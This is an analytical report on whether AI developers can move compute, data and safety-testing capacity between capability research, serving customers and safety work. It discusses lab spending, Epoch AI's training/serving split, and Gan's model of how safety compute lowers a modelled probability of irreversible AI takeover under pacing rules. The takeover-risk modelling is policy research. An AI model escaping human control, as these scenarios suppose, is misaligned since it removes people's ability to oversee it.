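# Whether computing power, data and safety-testing capacity can be moved between AI projects

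## What the resources are and what it means to substitute one use for another

AI developers divide three limited resources (computing power, data and the capacity to test models for danger) among making new models, running finished models for customers, and making models less likely to cause harm. How freely a unit of each resource can move between these uses became a practical question of AI policy in 2026, as proposals spread for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the advance of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. Some of these proposals would keep a company's chips running but change the work they do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that cuts *capability research* (experiments, data work and training meant to make models more able) from 66% of its computing power to 20%, while using 51% to serve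 customers.

A developer that wants to give safety work more resources has to work out which ones it can move, which use to take them from, and what would be lost. The old use is left with fewer resources, and a unit may also be worth less in its new use than in its old one. Most of the disagreement is about how much less it is worth.

### The three resources

*Compute* is the computing work that AI chips can do, usually counted in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). It requires specialised chips, data centres and electricity, which most independent developers rent. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company uses four families of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD) and spent years building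 the software that assigns work among them. Compute was also Anthropic's largest expense in 2025, at $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*, which is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the research group Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of simple 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with wide margins of error on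 both.

*Data* is the text, code, images, recorded conversations and practice tasks that models learn from. People write some of it, and developers generate a growing share of the rest by running existing models, so part of the compute budget goes to producing data.

*Safety-testing capacity* is the combination of people, test tasks, test environments, model access and compute that allows someone to find out what a model can and will do. It overlaps with *safety research*, which is work meant to make models less likely to cause harm. This report labels work "capability" or "safety" by its intended purpose, but the results may not match the label. A *spillover* is a gain in capability from safety work, or a gain in safety from capability work. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may well improve both capability and safety.

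### Moving a unit, replacing an input, sharing a unit

Shifting resources between AI projects can mean any of three things, and it is easy to mistake proof of one for proof of another.

Saying that a resource can be moved may mean that a unit of it can go to a different use. A resource is *fungible* when any unit can replace any other without loss, as with banknotes. An hour on an H100 chip seems a reasonable example, since the same chip can process customers' questions at noon and run a safety experiment at midnight. A *specific* resource is worth much less in any other use. For example, a set of virology exam questions is of little help to a team studying whether models deceive their users.

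Contracts can prevent a developer from reassigning computing power even when it is technically possible. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to customers through their own platforms. The chips used for this could also run research, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that developers may have no operational control over such capacity, and so no way to switch it to research. It estimates that this capacity was roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

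Or they may mean that one input can stand in for another, such as more compute for fewer researchers. Inputs that can replace one another are *substitutes*, and inputs that are worth little without one another are *complements*. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a cost-minimising firm uses when their relative price changes by 1%. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers, a firm with an elasticity of 0.5 raises its compute per researcher by about 5%, and a firm with an elasticity of 2 raises it by about 20%. When the elasticity is near zero, the firm needs the inputs in nearly fixed proportions, so extra compute without extra researchers adds almost nothing. When it is above 1, a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one more or less indefinitely.

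It is hard to tell from a company's accounts whether compute and staff are substitutes or complements, as Anthropic's use of its own product shows. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, overtook its monthly spending on staff (excluding stock awards) in April 2026. This suggests that compute is replacing people, as does Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, where "leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Yet Rai also notes that Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, which is what one would expect if more compute made each engineer more valuable. Growth in demand for Claude would also have increased hiring, so the figures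 cannot settle the question.

The remaining possibility is that two projects use the same unit at once. A resource is *non-rival* when many can use it without using it up. A file of ten thousand conversations can train a chatbot and a misuse filter at the same time, but once a training run uses a chip-hour, no other project can use it. Anthropic says that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models on the answers. Anthropic lost none of its data through the copying, only some of its lead, but the chip-hours used to produce the answers could not be used again.

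In practice, a resource can have one of the three properties and lack another. A developer might be free to use its chip-hours on any project and still gain little safety from moving them, because its safety team is short of people. A dataset might be open to every team at once but useful to only one.

### Where the compute goes

The best public account of one developer's compute comes from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of that year, including $2.38 billion on *serving* paying customers. Serving, or inference, means running a finished model to answer requests, rather than training it.

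Anthropic did not publish the rest of the split, so the outlet worked it out by subtraction. It attributed at most $640 million to free access to Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. The figures for OpenAI are rougher and come from Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

| | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 |
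|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute spending | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | about $6.8bn | about $16.3bn |
| Serving customers | $1.02bn (44%) | $2.38bn (27%) | about $1.8bn (26%) | about half |
| Free access | up to $0.12bn | up to $0.64bn | not separate | not separate |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20bn (52%) | at least $5.93bn (66%) | about $5bn (74%) | about half |

The OpenAI figure for 2024 assumes that research compute was written off over two years. Journalists had seen documents in which OpenAI reported $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute that it was writing off over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and arrived at $5 billion for research and development, including training. Without the doubling, research and development would still be 69% of the total, so the assumption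 makes little difference. The documents' date may matter more, because they are from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter. They also presumably leave out the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for research and development, or 55% of the year's total.

Anthropic's last line combines capability research with safety research, which by the company's own estimate took about 6% of research compute in one week of July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It also includes Claude's work for Anthropic's staff, the value of which rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Rai. This work uses compute in the same way as serving customers, since in both cases a finished model answers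 requests. The split between customers and research therefore differs from the split between running models and training them, and a good deal of "research" compute already does the kind of work that customers buy. The 66% that Dean and Larsen start from happens to equal Anthropic's share for this whole category, which would make it too high as an estimate of capability research alone.

Anthropic's serving share fell by 17 points in a year, and OpenAI's rose by about 20, but no use shrank at either company. Anthropic's spending on paying customers more than doubled while the serving share fell, and OpenAI's research spending rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion while the research share fell. Both companies changed the mix by deciding where new capacity went, without having to take chips from an existing use. These figures are therefore weak evidence about how easily developers can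 move compute that is already in use.

Growth this fast also makes a pacing proposal less demanding. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's rate at threefold. If a company froze capability research at its present size and sent all its new compute elsewhere, that research would fall from 66% of the total to 20% once the total had grown 3.3 times. This would take about ten months at a fourfold annual rate and about thirteen at threefold. To reach 20% next week, the company would have to cut capability research by more than two thirds.

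### The small share of final training runs

AI companies spend most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than the final training runs behind released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of those final runs with each company's total spending on research and development compute. The final runs' share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before the companies committed to them, and models they never released.

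The OpenAI and Z.ai figures are close even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much. MiniMax's higher figure depends largely on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the figure drops to about 12%, which is an underestimate because the total still includes whatever research went into Hailuo. Three companies are a small sample, but none of them appears to use most of its research compute on the training run the public hears about.

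A developer would free relatively little compute by cancelling its final training run. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 accounted for about 7% of its compute spending. Most of the compute that safety research could take from capability research is spread across many experiments, and someone would have to decide which ones to stop.

### Why dollars are not work

All of these shares are shares of money. The amount of computing that a dollar buys depends on how busy the chips are. Denain and Wu convert between the two like this:

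cost = operations ÷ (the chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

*Utilisation* is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves. The assumed range for ordinary training is 15% to 35%. Nvidia's H800 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations on H800s costs about $16 million at 35% utilisation and about $37 million at 15%.

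Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail and people stop to debug. If experiments kept chips half as busy as final runs do, the 9.6% of the money that OpenAI spent on final runs would account for about 17.5% of the arithmetic. A dollar moved from a large run to a set of small safety experiments would then buy half as many operations. It might still produce more knowledge, which neither dollars nor operations measure.

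Prices vary as well. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 42% as much on cloud compute as OpenAI, yet at the end of the year it had about 75% as much capacity, measured in electrical power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, that its Trainium and TPU chips may be cheaper or do less computation per watt, or that the two figures may count different things. The power figure also comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, so it may be biased.

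The rate changes from quarter to quarter even within one company. When demand exceeds the capacity Anthropic has reserved, the company rents more at short notice and pays extra. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts this short-term compute at $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the quarter's $9.86 billion total reported by Sacra, an investment research site. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, which Anthropic blamed mainly on the short-term rentals.

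Dean and Larsen propose that companies log chip-hours, weighted by type of chip, which avoids the price problem. Such a log would not by itself show whether the chips were busy or half idle. H100-equivalents have a related weakness, since they compare chips by their theoretical peak performance. The H800 matches the H100 on that measure but moves data more slowly, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for it.

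### Three views

There are three broad views of what happens when a developer tries to move compute to safety work. The first is that compute is one pool, so a chip-hour can go to any use and management decides how to divide it. This fits Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The second is that compute is tied to its use, because the type of chip, the network around it, the software and the contract all suit a chip-hour to the job the developer got it for, and it loses part of its value when it moves. The third is that the inputs depend on one another, so even a chip-hour that moves without loss adds little without researchers, data and good experiments.

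## The view that compute is one pool and its division is a choice

Anthropic gives the clearest statement that compute is one pool. Its prospectus of October 2026 describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The economist Li Gan quotes that phrase in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), along with Anthropic's remark that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". If this is right, safety research gets little compute because managers choose to give it little, and they could give it more at short notice.

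Anthropic has worked to make its compute interchangeable. It says its software for assigning work among four families of chips lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which relays a Fortune report. Software that can place a job on any of these chips can presumably also switch a chip to a different kind of job.

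The company has also committed to paying for most of this capacity whether or not it uses it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report from September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel or would owe regardless of use. The bill stays the same when a team stops using its chips, so an hour of safety research takes the place of whatever else the chips would have done. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has, as Tom's Hardware reports, so it could sell any hour that researchers gave up.

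This is good evidence of how Anthropic plans, but a prospectus is written to sell shares, and this one contains no measurements of how much less work a chip does per hour when it is moved to a different job. Anthropic warns in the same filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. Competition also limits how Anthropic can divide its compute. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the prospectus in the newsletter thezvi, reads Anthropic's core business plan as building AI that helps build its own successors, and notes its claim that rivals will beat it if it fails at this. A company that believes this will be reluctant to cut research, even if its chips could easily be moved to other work.

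### An even split between training and serving

Even if any chip-hour can do any job, a company has to decide how many hours to give each job. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a developer should use roughly as much compute to train models as to serve them.

The argument starts from the observation that training a large model took nearly as much computing as a year of answering users, though there was no obvious reason for the two to be close. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Developers trained large models of the time on about 10 trillion tokens. Each token takes about three times as much computing in training as in generation, because training adds a backward pass through the model that takes about twice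 as much computing as the forward pass. A training run therefore took as much computing as generating about 30 trillion tokens.

According to Epoch AI, this is because developers can trade training compute for the compute used to answer requests, or the reverse, without changing the quality of the answers. For example, a developer can train a smaller model on more data than is usual for its size, which takes more compute in training but less for every later answer. It can also train less and have the model do more work on each request, by reasoning step by step or by producing many answers and keeping the best. A 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that each of these techniques reduces one kind of compute by about a factor of ten and increases the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. For simplicity, Epoch AI treats the two factors as equal.

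Suppose a developer spends 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) on training and 100 on serving. If it spends ten times as much on training, it can serve the same answers with a tenth of the compute. The total falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20, so the original split was wasteful. Likewise, a developer that spends far too much on training can reduce its total by training less and spending more on serving.

In general, let a developer that multiplies its training compute by 10^β be able to divide its serving compute by 10^α at the same quality. If it starts with training compute T and serving compute I, the mixes that give equal quality cost

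total = T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

where t is how far the developer has moved towards training. If T and I are already the cheapest mix, the total is at its minimum at t = 0, and its slope there must be zero. The slope at that point is ln 10 × (βT − αI), so βT = αI. Training should then get a fraction α/(α + β) of the compute and serving should get the rest, which is half each when the trade is even.

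When the trade is uneven, the split that minimises total compute gives more to whichever kind saves more of the other. Suppose ten times the training compute cuts serving compute by a factor of a hundred, so that β = 1 and α = 2, and the developer divides 300 zettaFLOP equally between the two. Multiplying training by 10^0.1 and dividing serving by 10^0.2 lowers the total to about 283. If the developer starts with 200 for training and 100 for serving, the same move raises the total to about 315, and no other move along the trade-off lowers it.

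Small departures from the best split require little extra compute. With an even trade between training and serving and 150 zettaFLOP for each, a developer that trains with 26% more and serves with 21% less needs about 308 zettaFLOP in total instead of 300. Doubling training and halving serving takes 375. So a company near its best split can move a good deal of compute between the two uses, as the one-pool view would suggest, but a large shift requires much more compute in total, even when the chips lose no efficiency.

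Epoch AI's argument requires more than fungible chips. Chips have to be able to move between training and serving, and more compute in one also has to make up for less in the other in producing good answers. The calculation assumes that an operation is equally expensive in both uses and that the developer knows future demand. Epoch AI acknowledges that serving may face tighter limits on memory bandwidth, that compute bought later is cheaper, and that real developers cannot foresee demand, but it thinks the rough result would still hold. A more serious possibility is that a company has no trade-offs left because it has already used every known way of saving on serving, yet still spends most of its compute there.

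Actual spending fits the argument but is a weak test of it. Research and training took between half and three quarters of compute spending at both OpenAI and Anthropic, if Anthropic's internal use of Claude counts as research. The argument rules out only very lopsided splits, since with β = 1, α would have to be below 0.1 or above 10 for one use to get ten times as much compute as the other. It is also unclear what counts as training. OpenAI's final training runs took about 7% of its 2024 compute spending, against about 26% for serving, but the comparison changes greatly if failed experiments count as part of a model's cost.

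### Adding safety research and danger

Epoch AI's argument covers only two uses of compute, neither dangerous. Gan adds safety research and a probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

Gan divides compute into a share x for capability research, a share s for safety research and a share i for customers, with

x + s + i = 1

so that a point gained by one use is a point lost by another. At the start, capability research has 50%, safety research 5% and customers 45%, and Gan calls this division full speed. The total stock of compute, K, doubles every six months.

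Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 AI can fully automate coding, and at 1 it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan takes these milestones, and the 18 months between them at full speed, from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the forecasting group published in August 2026. Capability advances at the rate

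pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

where φ(F) is how productive AI of that capability is at research. It rises tenfold between the two milestones, since better models speed up the work on their successors. The exponent ε is one half in the baseline, so a lab that halves its research share still goes 1/√2, or about 71%, as fast at the same date and level of capability.

The delay from halving research is easy to work out. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. By month t a full-speed lab has accumulated research capacity in proportion to 2^(t/12) − 1, which comes to 1.83 after 18 months. A lab with half the research share accumulates capacity at 71% of that rate, so it finishes when

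2^(t/12) − 1 = 1.83 × √2 ≈ 2.59

which gives t ≈ 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in compute the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens it because the slower lab reaches the later stages at a time when it has more chips.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces all later danger in proportion:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The *hazard* is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. h(F) is the danger of running models of a given capability for a month, so a slower lab is exposed to more of it. k(F) is the danger from each step up in capability, and it depends only on how far the lab goes. If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At the starting safety share, S grows by 0.086 a month, so about eight months of safety work halves all the danger that follows.

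A bigger safety share speeds this up, though not by much:

learning rate relative to the start = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because developers learn from studying the models they have already deployed. The other half rises with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% raises learning by ½ × (√2 − 1), or about a fifth, and cuts the time needed to halve the danger from about eight months to just under seven. Doubling the rate of learning would take nine times the compute, or 45% of the company's total. In this model, compute moves between uses without loss, but each additional chip-hour of safety research adds less than the one before.

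### Who should give up the compute

The extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe as far as possible under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. No capability milestone may slip by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the lab.

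If the extra compute for safety comes from customers, capability research stays on schedule. The limit on lost services then allows a constant safety share of 14.8%, and the customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. Because Gan values services by the square root of the compute that customers use, adjusted for model quality, each further percentage point taken from customers reduces the value of services by more than the last.

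Moving compute from capability research to safety slows capability progress. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level of capability, but it also means more months at each level. The first effect is larger in the baseline, where a point of safety compute taken from research removes 25% more hazard than a point taken from customers. But customers wait longer for better models, and for the chips that become available to them when capability research is finished.

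How much service customers lose when research finishes later depends on whether they can use the chips it frees. If they can use all of them, their share of compute jumps to 95% when research finishes, so any delay loses them a lot of service. Taking safety compute from research then removes 0.062 units of hazard per unit of service lost, against 0.084 for taking it from customers, so taking it from customers is better. If customers can't use the freed chips, the figure for research rises to 0.111 and taking it from research is better. The two options are equal when customers' share after research finishes is 63.5%. Above that share, the regulator should take safety compute from customers, and below it, capability research should give some up too.

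This result is slightly awkward for anyone who hopes that interchangeable compute will make it possible to slow capability research with little loss. The more easily research chips can be switched to serving customers, the more customers lose from a delay, and the stronger the case for taking safety compute from customers. The AI lab in Gan's baseline should take safety compute from customers if its compute is one pool.

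Using Anthropic's accounts, Gan reaches the opposite recommendation, because Anthropic appears to spend a larger share of its compute on research than the lab in the baseline. When research takes more than 64% of compute, a lab gives up less by taking compute from capability research than from customers, even if customers can use every chip. Losing a percentage point of compute delays a larger research programme less (0.09 months at a 65% share, against 0.11 at 50%), and it affects customers more when their share is small. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 62% and then at least 73% for everything else. The second figure is above the 64% threshold.

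However, "everything else" includes safety research and free users, who may have taken up to 7% of spending. Subtracting the full 7% leaves 66%. If safety work took about 6% of that, as Anthropic estimated for one week in July, capability research was at about 62%, just under the threshold. Some of that 62% is staff using Claude for other things. Gan accepts that the true share could be below 64%. The accounts put Anthropic near the threshold but do not show which side it is on.

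Gan also argues from Anthropic's behaviour. The company says that customers want more compute than it has, and it calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that it values an hour of compute used for research above the revenue that hour would earn from customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of its rivals. A regulator who also cared about catastrophe would therefore take compute for safety from research before rationing customers any further. I think this argument is more persuasive than the one from the share of spending, because it does not depend on a precise threshold.

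 It does assume that Anthropic could have sold the compute at a good price, which a queue of customers suggests.

### Assumptions that reverse the answer

The 63.5% threshold depends on several assumptions about which there is little evidence. Gan changes them one at a time and recalculates it. Safety research keeps 5% of compute, so customers can use at most 95% after capability research finishes. A threshold above 95% therefore means that capability research is always the cheaper source, and a threshold below the customers' original share means that customers always are. Customers start with 45%, except in the two rows that change research's starting share. They start with 30% when research has 65%, and with 60% when research has 35%.

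| Change to the baseline | Threshold | Cheaper source of safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on how much compute customers can use |
| Capability research starts at 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts at 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Research pace responds weakly to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Research pace is proportional to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
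| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| The value of services levels off faster (exponent 0.25) | 239.9% | Capability research |
| The value of services levels off more slowly (exponent 0.75) | 42.9% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Capability research |

The time between the two milestones barely changes the threshold, which is 60.6% for 9 months and 60.9% for 36 months.

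Demirer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that customers buy just over 1% more tokens when the price falls by 1%, which is some evidence of how quickly the value of services levels off. In Gan's framework, demand that responds this little means that extra compute is worth very little to customers who already have some, so losing the last unit would matter little to them, but losing earlier units would matter a lot.

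As customers give up more, the cost of each further unit rises steeply, and the threshold becomes so high that capability research is always the cheaper source. But these are short-run estimates, and customers may respond more to prices once they have had time to build products around cheaper AI.

### The fall in risk from 75% to 51%

Gan calculates that moving compute from customers to safety work would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so the result shows what would follow if they held and is not a forecast.

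The AI Futures Project gave the 75% "for the sake of example" as the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed. The group also suggested that risk-based regulation might lower the chance to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China, and stressed that it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to make safe. Gan reads the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety work continuing, and sets the productivity of safety research so that the model reproduces that figure. Gan therefore assumes from the start that a year of safety work greatly reduces the risk. If the pause reduced the risk only to 50%, the same policy would leave it at 58%. If the pause reduced it to 30%, the policy would leave it at 43%.

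If the full-speed risk is 25% and the pause has a proportional effect, the policy lowers the risk to 14%. The 63.5% threshold is the same in both cases because it depends on ratios of hazards, which do not change when all the hazards shrink in proportion.

The result also depends heavily on two other assumptions. Gan's baseline treats the danger as over once AI reaches the final milestone, on the idea that AI still under control at that point could help make its successors safe. If the danger instead continues at its final rate, a constant safety share of 14.5% reduces the risk only from 99.98% to 99.25%. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the same share reduces the risk from 97.9% to 96.8%. Both tests keep the underlying danger fixed, so the starting risk is higher than 75% in each.

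Much of the fall to 51% comes from timing. A constant safety share of 14.8% brings the risk to 57.7%. If safety research gets 25.8% until capability reaches 0.3 and 5% afterwards, the risk is 52.1%, and a schedule with twelve stages brings it to 51.0%. Early safety work is more valuable because it protects against all the danger still to come, and customers lose less from it because models are weaker and compute is scarcer at the start. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point at this budget, so the schedule matters much more than where the compute for safety comes from.

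That schedule also relies heavily on compute being one pool. It starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research, about seven times the original 5%, and returns to that share by the halfway point in capability. Gan's equation for safety learning has no term for researchers, so in the model the extra chips are productive from the first day. Gan also takes the total stock of compute as given and models only one lab, using the 12-month limit to represent a rival. The cost of each policy changes in separate cases where safety work also advances capability.

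### Minimum shares as policy

The AI Futures Project has proposed a regulation based on the one-pool view. It describes its proposals as tentative and wrote them in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the means to pace AI. The four options are a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute, a rule that AI companies may do AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier (perhaps nine), and a limit on the risk each company may create.

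Under minimum shares, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving up to 5% for capability research. Requiring 100% for outside customers would amount to a pause. The group supports the customer minimum because customers bring in revenue, which makes the rule easier for companies to bear, and the safety minimum because some safety research needs a lot of compute.

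The publication requirement exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that used its safety compute to make models more capable would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research, and raise it towards 25% if the arrangement worked. Auditors inside the companies would check the percentages.

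Such a rule would require Anthropic to move a great deal of the compute it already uses. In the first half of 2026, paying and free users received at most 34% of its compute spending. If the company sent all its new capacity to customers, their share would reach 70% when total compute had grown 2.2 times, which would take about seven months if compute quadrupled each year. By then the safety minimum would equal 55% of the company's original compute, against roughly 4% for safety research now. Capability research would have to shrink by more than four fifths in absolute terms, so growth alone could not meet both minimums that quickly. Customers would also have to want twice the share they now receive, and Gan points out that proposals like this one rest on the assumption that they can use that much.

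Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of the delay. If capability research falls from 50% of compute to 5%, the time between the milestones grows from 18 months to about 33, a delay of 15 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would. That raises the effective share to 10% and shortens the period to about 28 months, a delay of 10 months. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped entirely, so only the shorter delay would fit within the US lead.

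Interchangeable compute also creates the loopholes. A company could have an outside firm buy a model's answers and return them as training data for the next model. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data. Companies could still produce training data before a pause, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

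The AI Futures Project itself considers fixed shares second best. They are easy to measure, and harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes than a limit based on judgments of risk. But a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, and the group would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's results favour putting compute into safety early, and mostly favour early cuts to capability research too, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger.

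The disagreement is largely about whether safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of safety work is worth the same throughout. For safety research to gain compute relative to customers over time, its productivity would have to more than triple between the two milestones, and even that might not be enough.

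## The view that chips are tied to particular uses

In Gan's model, every chip that moves to safety research does useful work there from the first day. Someone who thinks that chips are tied to their present uses would expect a loss on each one. The economist Oliver Williamson, who shared the Nobel prize in 2009, supplied the idea that makes this expectation precise. *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991) is one of the works in which Williamson discusses *asset specificity*, the degree to which an asset loses productive value when it goes to another use or another user. As a fraction:

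specificity = 1 − (value in the next best use ÷ value in the present use)

A chip-hour worth $4 to the team that has it and $3 to the next best user has a specificity of 0.25. A banknote has a specificity of 0, while a railway line that runs to a single mine has a specificity close to 1, because without the mine the line is worth little more than its scrap metal.

An asset can be easy to move to another use but hard to move to another user, or the reverse. Anthropic might switch a chip from training to serving models in an afternoon and still be unable to transfer it to a university. One AI company might easily transfer a data centre to another, although neither could use it for anything except running AI models.

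Williamson expected the owners and users of specific assets to sign long contracts or merge, because otherwise one side could exploit the other's lack of alternatives. If nobody else would pay the supplier of the $4 chip-hour more than $3, the team can push the price down towards $3 once the supplier has built the data centre. Economists call this *hold-up*. In a 1987 study of American coal contracts, the economist Paul Joskow found that power stations beside a mine signed much longer contracts than stations that could buy from many mines, which supports the theory. Long contracts for chips may therefore be a sign that the chips are specific, though there are other reasons to sign them.

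### Fast links for training, fast memory for serving

A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which have to combine their results at every step before any of them can continue, so one slow link delays them all. Google connects its seventh-generation TPUs with copper cable into cubes of 64 chips, and connects the cubes through optical switches into pods of up to 9,216 chips, according to Converge Digest. The same 9,216 chips on an ordinary network would count as the same number of H100-equivalents but would be poorly suited to training a large model.

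Serving tends to be limited instead by how fast a chip can read its memory. To write each token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training). An H100's memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so reading a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. With one user, the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, because a single pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them. Keeping this chip's arithmetic units busy would take about 300 users, and each user's conversation also takes up memory.

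Some chips can run finished models but can't train them. Google's first TPU, which it began using in 2015, did its arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers, which are precise enough to run a model but too coarse for the tiny adjustments that training makes. A team that needs more compute for training can't use such chips.

For chips that can do both jobs, the loss is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, they assume only 5% to 20%, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Their appendix instead gives 1% to 10%. At the midpoints of the ranges, a chip-hour moved from ordinary training to reinforcement learning does half as much arithmetic, or about a fifth as much using the appendix's figures.

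That gap, however, is weak evidence that chips are tied to particular uses. Generating answers is slow on every chip of this kind, so the job would run about as slowly on chips the developer had bought for it. The relevant loss is the difference in performance between the chip a job gets and the chip that would suit it best. No frontier developer appears to have published that figure for its fleet.

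The loss also depends on the direction of the move. A training cluster works well for serving customers, but part of its expensive network then sits idle. Cottier and colleagues' *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the network between servers accounts for 9% to 13% of the cost of developing a frontier model, including staff, so the network's share of the hardware cost alone is higher. Scattered serving chips cannot do a large training run until someone connects them.

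The two kinds of cluster differ less than they used to. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it serves its V3 and R1 models by spreading each one over groups of 32 chips to read users' prompts and groups of 144 to write the answers. The chips in a group exchange data continually. A company that serves its models this way needs fast links for serving as well as for training, so it already owns clusters on which researchers could train a fairly large model.

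### Rewriting a model for another chip

A model is a set of numbers and a list of operations on them, so in principle any sufficiently capable chip can run it, but engineers write and tune the low-level routines separately for each chip family. Nvidia's chips use a software platform called CUDA, TPUs rely on XLA, a compiler that translates programs into instructions for the chip, and Amazon has its own tools for Trainium.

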